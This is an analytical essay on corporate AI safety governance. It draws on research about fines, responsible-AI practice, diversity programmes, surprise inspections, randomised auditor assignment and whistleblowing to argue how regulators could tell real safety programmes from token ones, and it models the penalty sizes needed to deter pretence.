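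Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt obliged not to impose on the teachers, and then came to see extra care as a service they could buy. They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on obligation, in which parents learned from the fine that the worst that could happen to them was not very bad. The fine was less than 1 per cent of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, so a much larger one might well have worked. An AI company's lawyers and accountants already treat many fines as prices, but its engineers may feel obliged to test properly. A small penalty for skipped tests could weaken that sense of obligation by showing managers how little the state values the tests.

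### Safety work inside AI companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI companies. It reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work, published between 2019 and August 2025. In these studies, "responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access to the subject but also an employer with an interest in it.

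The review finds real progress. Before 2022, many developers had never tested a model for unfair treatment of different groups, and those that had often improvised after a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe regular tests, specialised jobs and internal review committees. At some companies, employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Specialists say they have too few colleagues and too little time to make more than superficial checks before a release. Many fear their reviews are turning into box-ticking. The review also describes a few studies in finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their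 commitment, but rarely provided systematic support or qualified testers, which is close to the paper programme in the example.

Part of the problem is ignorance, which penalties for pretending would not fix. More than 120 studies also found that people responsible for this work lacked the necessary training. Some applied every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from deliberate pretence. Deng and colleagues therefore want regulation to build companies' skills as well as inspect their documents.

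These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with 27 people on average, and specialists who are asked about obstacles will report some. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Most examined older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because so little exists. The review supports the claim that symbolic compliance is a serious risk at technology companies in general, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the leading developers' safety work is symbolic.

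Interviews published by Ahlawat and colleagues in 2024 help explain how the gap arises. They spoke to 26 Americans who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had set up standard documents, tools and release procedures, but these often failed to change the product because the interviewees had no authority over it. They made the most progress when they presented a concern as a matter of product quality or future regulation. Concerns that fitted neither description tended to lead to no action. An incentive could lead managers to take more concerns seriously, but it would probably add only those the regulator names.

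In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) makes the more radical claim that regulation can reduce a company's control over its AI. He argues that companies under pressure add committees, policies and compliance roles until nobody has clear power to intervene. A decision to switch off a system has to pass through the legal, technical, risk and ethics departments, which each hold part of the responsibility. His first proposition is that more regulatory pressure is associated with more formal structures and less concentrated authority. His second is that it is associated with more symbolic structures, without a matching gain in control.

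Frimpong describes both propositions as exploratory and has not tested them. Much of his argument concerns banks, hospitals and other organisations that buy AI from suppliers and cannot inspect how it works, so it applies less to developers that train their own models. Researchers could run a test by measuring how long companies take to withdraw a faulty model before and after a new law, and comparing the change with any change at companies the law does not cover. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a related conjecture, also without data, that companies with the most capacity for compliance may be the best at managing appearances.

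### How a token programme can gain influence

A safety structure that a company creates for appearance may come to have real effects, because it gives its staff a mandate and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. A safety officer with a title and a written policy can insist on seeing a model when an engineer with the same worries could only ask. Advocates of reflexive law, which was meant to make companies examine themselves, hoped for this effect among others.

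Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested something similar in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They compared federal data on the workforces of 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with the diversity programmes those workplaces had adopted. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for diversity led to the broadest gains, and it also made training and mentoring more effective. Some of the structures that Edelman regarded as symbolic evidently did change practice.

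In a similar experiment at Stanford University, researchers had to complete an ethics review before a large AI funding programme released their grants (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). They first described their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then commented, and could ask for changes. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and went back to the researchers at least once on all the large ones and 29 per cent of the small ones.

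In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. This is one of the few direct observations of a conditional payment in AI, and the result is encouraging. But the researchers were assessing the review's effect on their own work, and they may not have wanted to criticise a body whose approval they would need for their next grant. They also had no competitor who could reach the market while the panel deliberated. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to other scarce resources, such as permission to hire. An AI developer might attach one to time on its largest computing clusters.

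Published promises can give outsiders influence as well. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bans false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company promises in its framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, an employee can quote that promise in a meeting and the state can enforce it. The law also gives the company a reason to write a vaguer promise next year. A promise to "assess relevant risks as appropriate" would satisfy the law and commit the company to almost nothing. A government that relies on companies' own standards therefore needs to set minimum requirements for them.

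A paper programme can be better than none, because it has staff, a budget line and a name that a determined manager can build on after an accident or a change of leadership. But the programme does harm if it leads the regulator to inspect less, the courts to excuse more or the public to stop worrying. In the example, the state also gives up $20 million a year.

### Making paper programmes cost more

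Unannounced checks raise the chance of discovery. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly picked for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not. Relative to the second group, injury rates in the first fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent. Californian safety inspectors generally arrive without notice, but the study did not measure the effect of surprise.

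Inspectors making an unannounced visit to an AI developer's office could ask that same day for all the messages between the safety team and the managers of a recent release. They could also run their own tests on the version of the model that customers use. Companies can prepare well for a test whose date and contents they know, as Volkswagen did. Surprise matters less for old records, which a company can't easily rewrite if it has to preserve them.

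Authority to stop a release is a more direct sign that a safety programme is real. Deng and colleagues found that internal review boards remain rare and often lack clear authority or resources. A company gives up nothing by granting a safety officer a veto if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using it. Even a body with formal power may be unable to use it effectively. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. That dispute was not about stopping a particular model, but a board that tried to stop one could face the same pressure.

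An inspector also can't judge a veto by how often the officer uses it. If the officer has approved all 40 releases, the models may all have been safe or the officer may be powerless. A quota of refusals would only lead companies to stage them. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. A file that records objections, changes and reasons is harder to fake than an organisation chart, although a company could still stage small disagreements.

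Measurement by independent outsiders reduces the need to judge the programme at all. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested independent auditing with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

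AI developers now usually choose their own outside testers. Deng and colleagues note that an evaluation is not truly independent if the company commissions it and controls its terms. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness, since developers would choose and pay them. Congress could copy Gujarat by having an agency assign the organisations to developers and collect the fees. The method would work best for faults that a second tester can reproduce, so it would do little about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

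Employees often know that a safety programme is only for show long before an inspector does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than the auditors or the financial regulator did. In health care, where informants can receive a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Most of the publicly named employees said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

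Legal protection helps employees only if it covers what they want to report. California's Senate Bill 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Staff whose managers simply ignore their safety advice may have neither to report. A law that offered a fee discount could close this gap by making it a violation to run a safety programme only for show, and by paying informants part of the discount the state recovers. Contracts can also silence employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

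Finally, the penalty has to exceed what the developer saves by pretending. New York's fines are at most $3 million per violation, so even if discovery were certain, the state would have to prove several violations to offset a saving of $13 million. But a penalty large enough to deter pretence also threatens honest developers if inspectors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors expose a fake programme one time in four, and wrongly condemn a real one after an honest failure one time in 20. Running a real programme then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed $65 million to outweigh the $13 million saving.

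If inspectors wrongly condemned one real programme in ten, the penalty would have to exceed about $87 million to deter pretence. A developer with a real programme would then expect to lose $8.7 million to mistaken penalties, more than the $5 million it gains from the discount, so it would do better to have no programme. Better inspectors therefore work better than a larger fine, because they catch more pretence and wrongly penalise fewer honest companies.

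The regulator should also let a developer leave the scheme without punishment. With the more accurate inspectors and a penalty of $80 million, a real programme earns the developer $1 million a year, having no programme earns nothing, and a paper programme loses $2 million. A developer that can no longer afford a real programme does best to tell the regulator and give up the discount. If leaving also meant repaying last year's $20 million, the developer would run a paper programme instead and risk the penalty.
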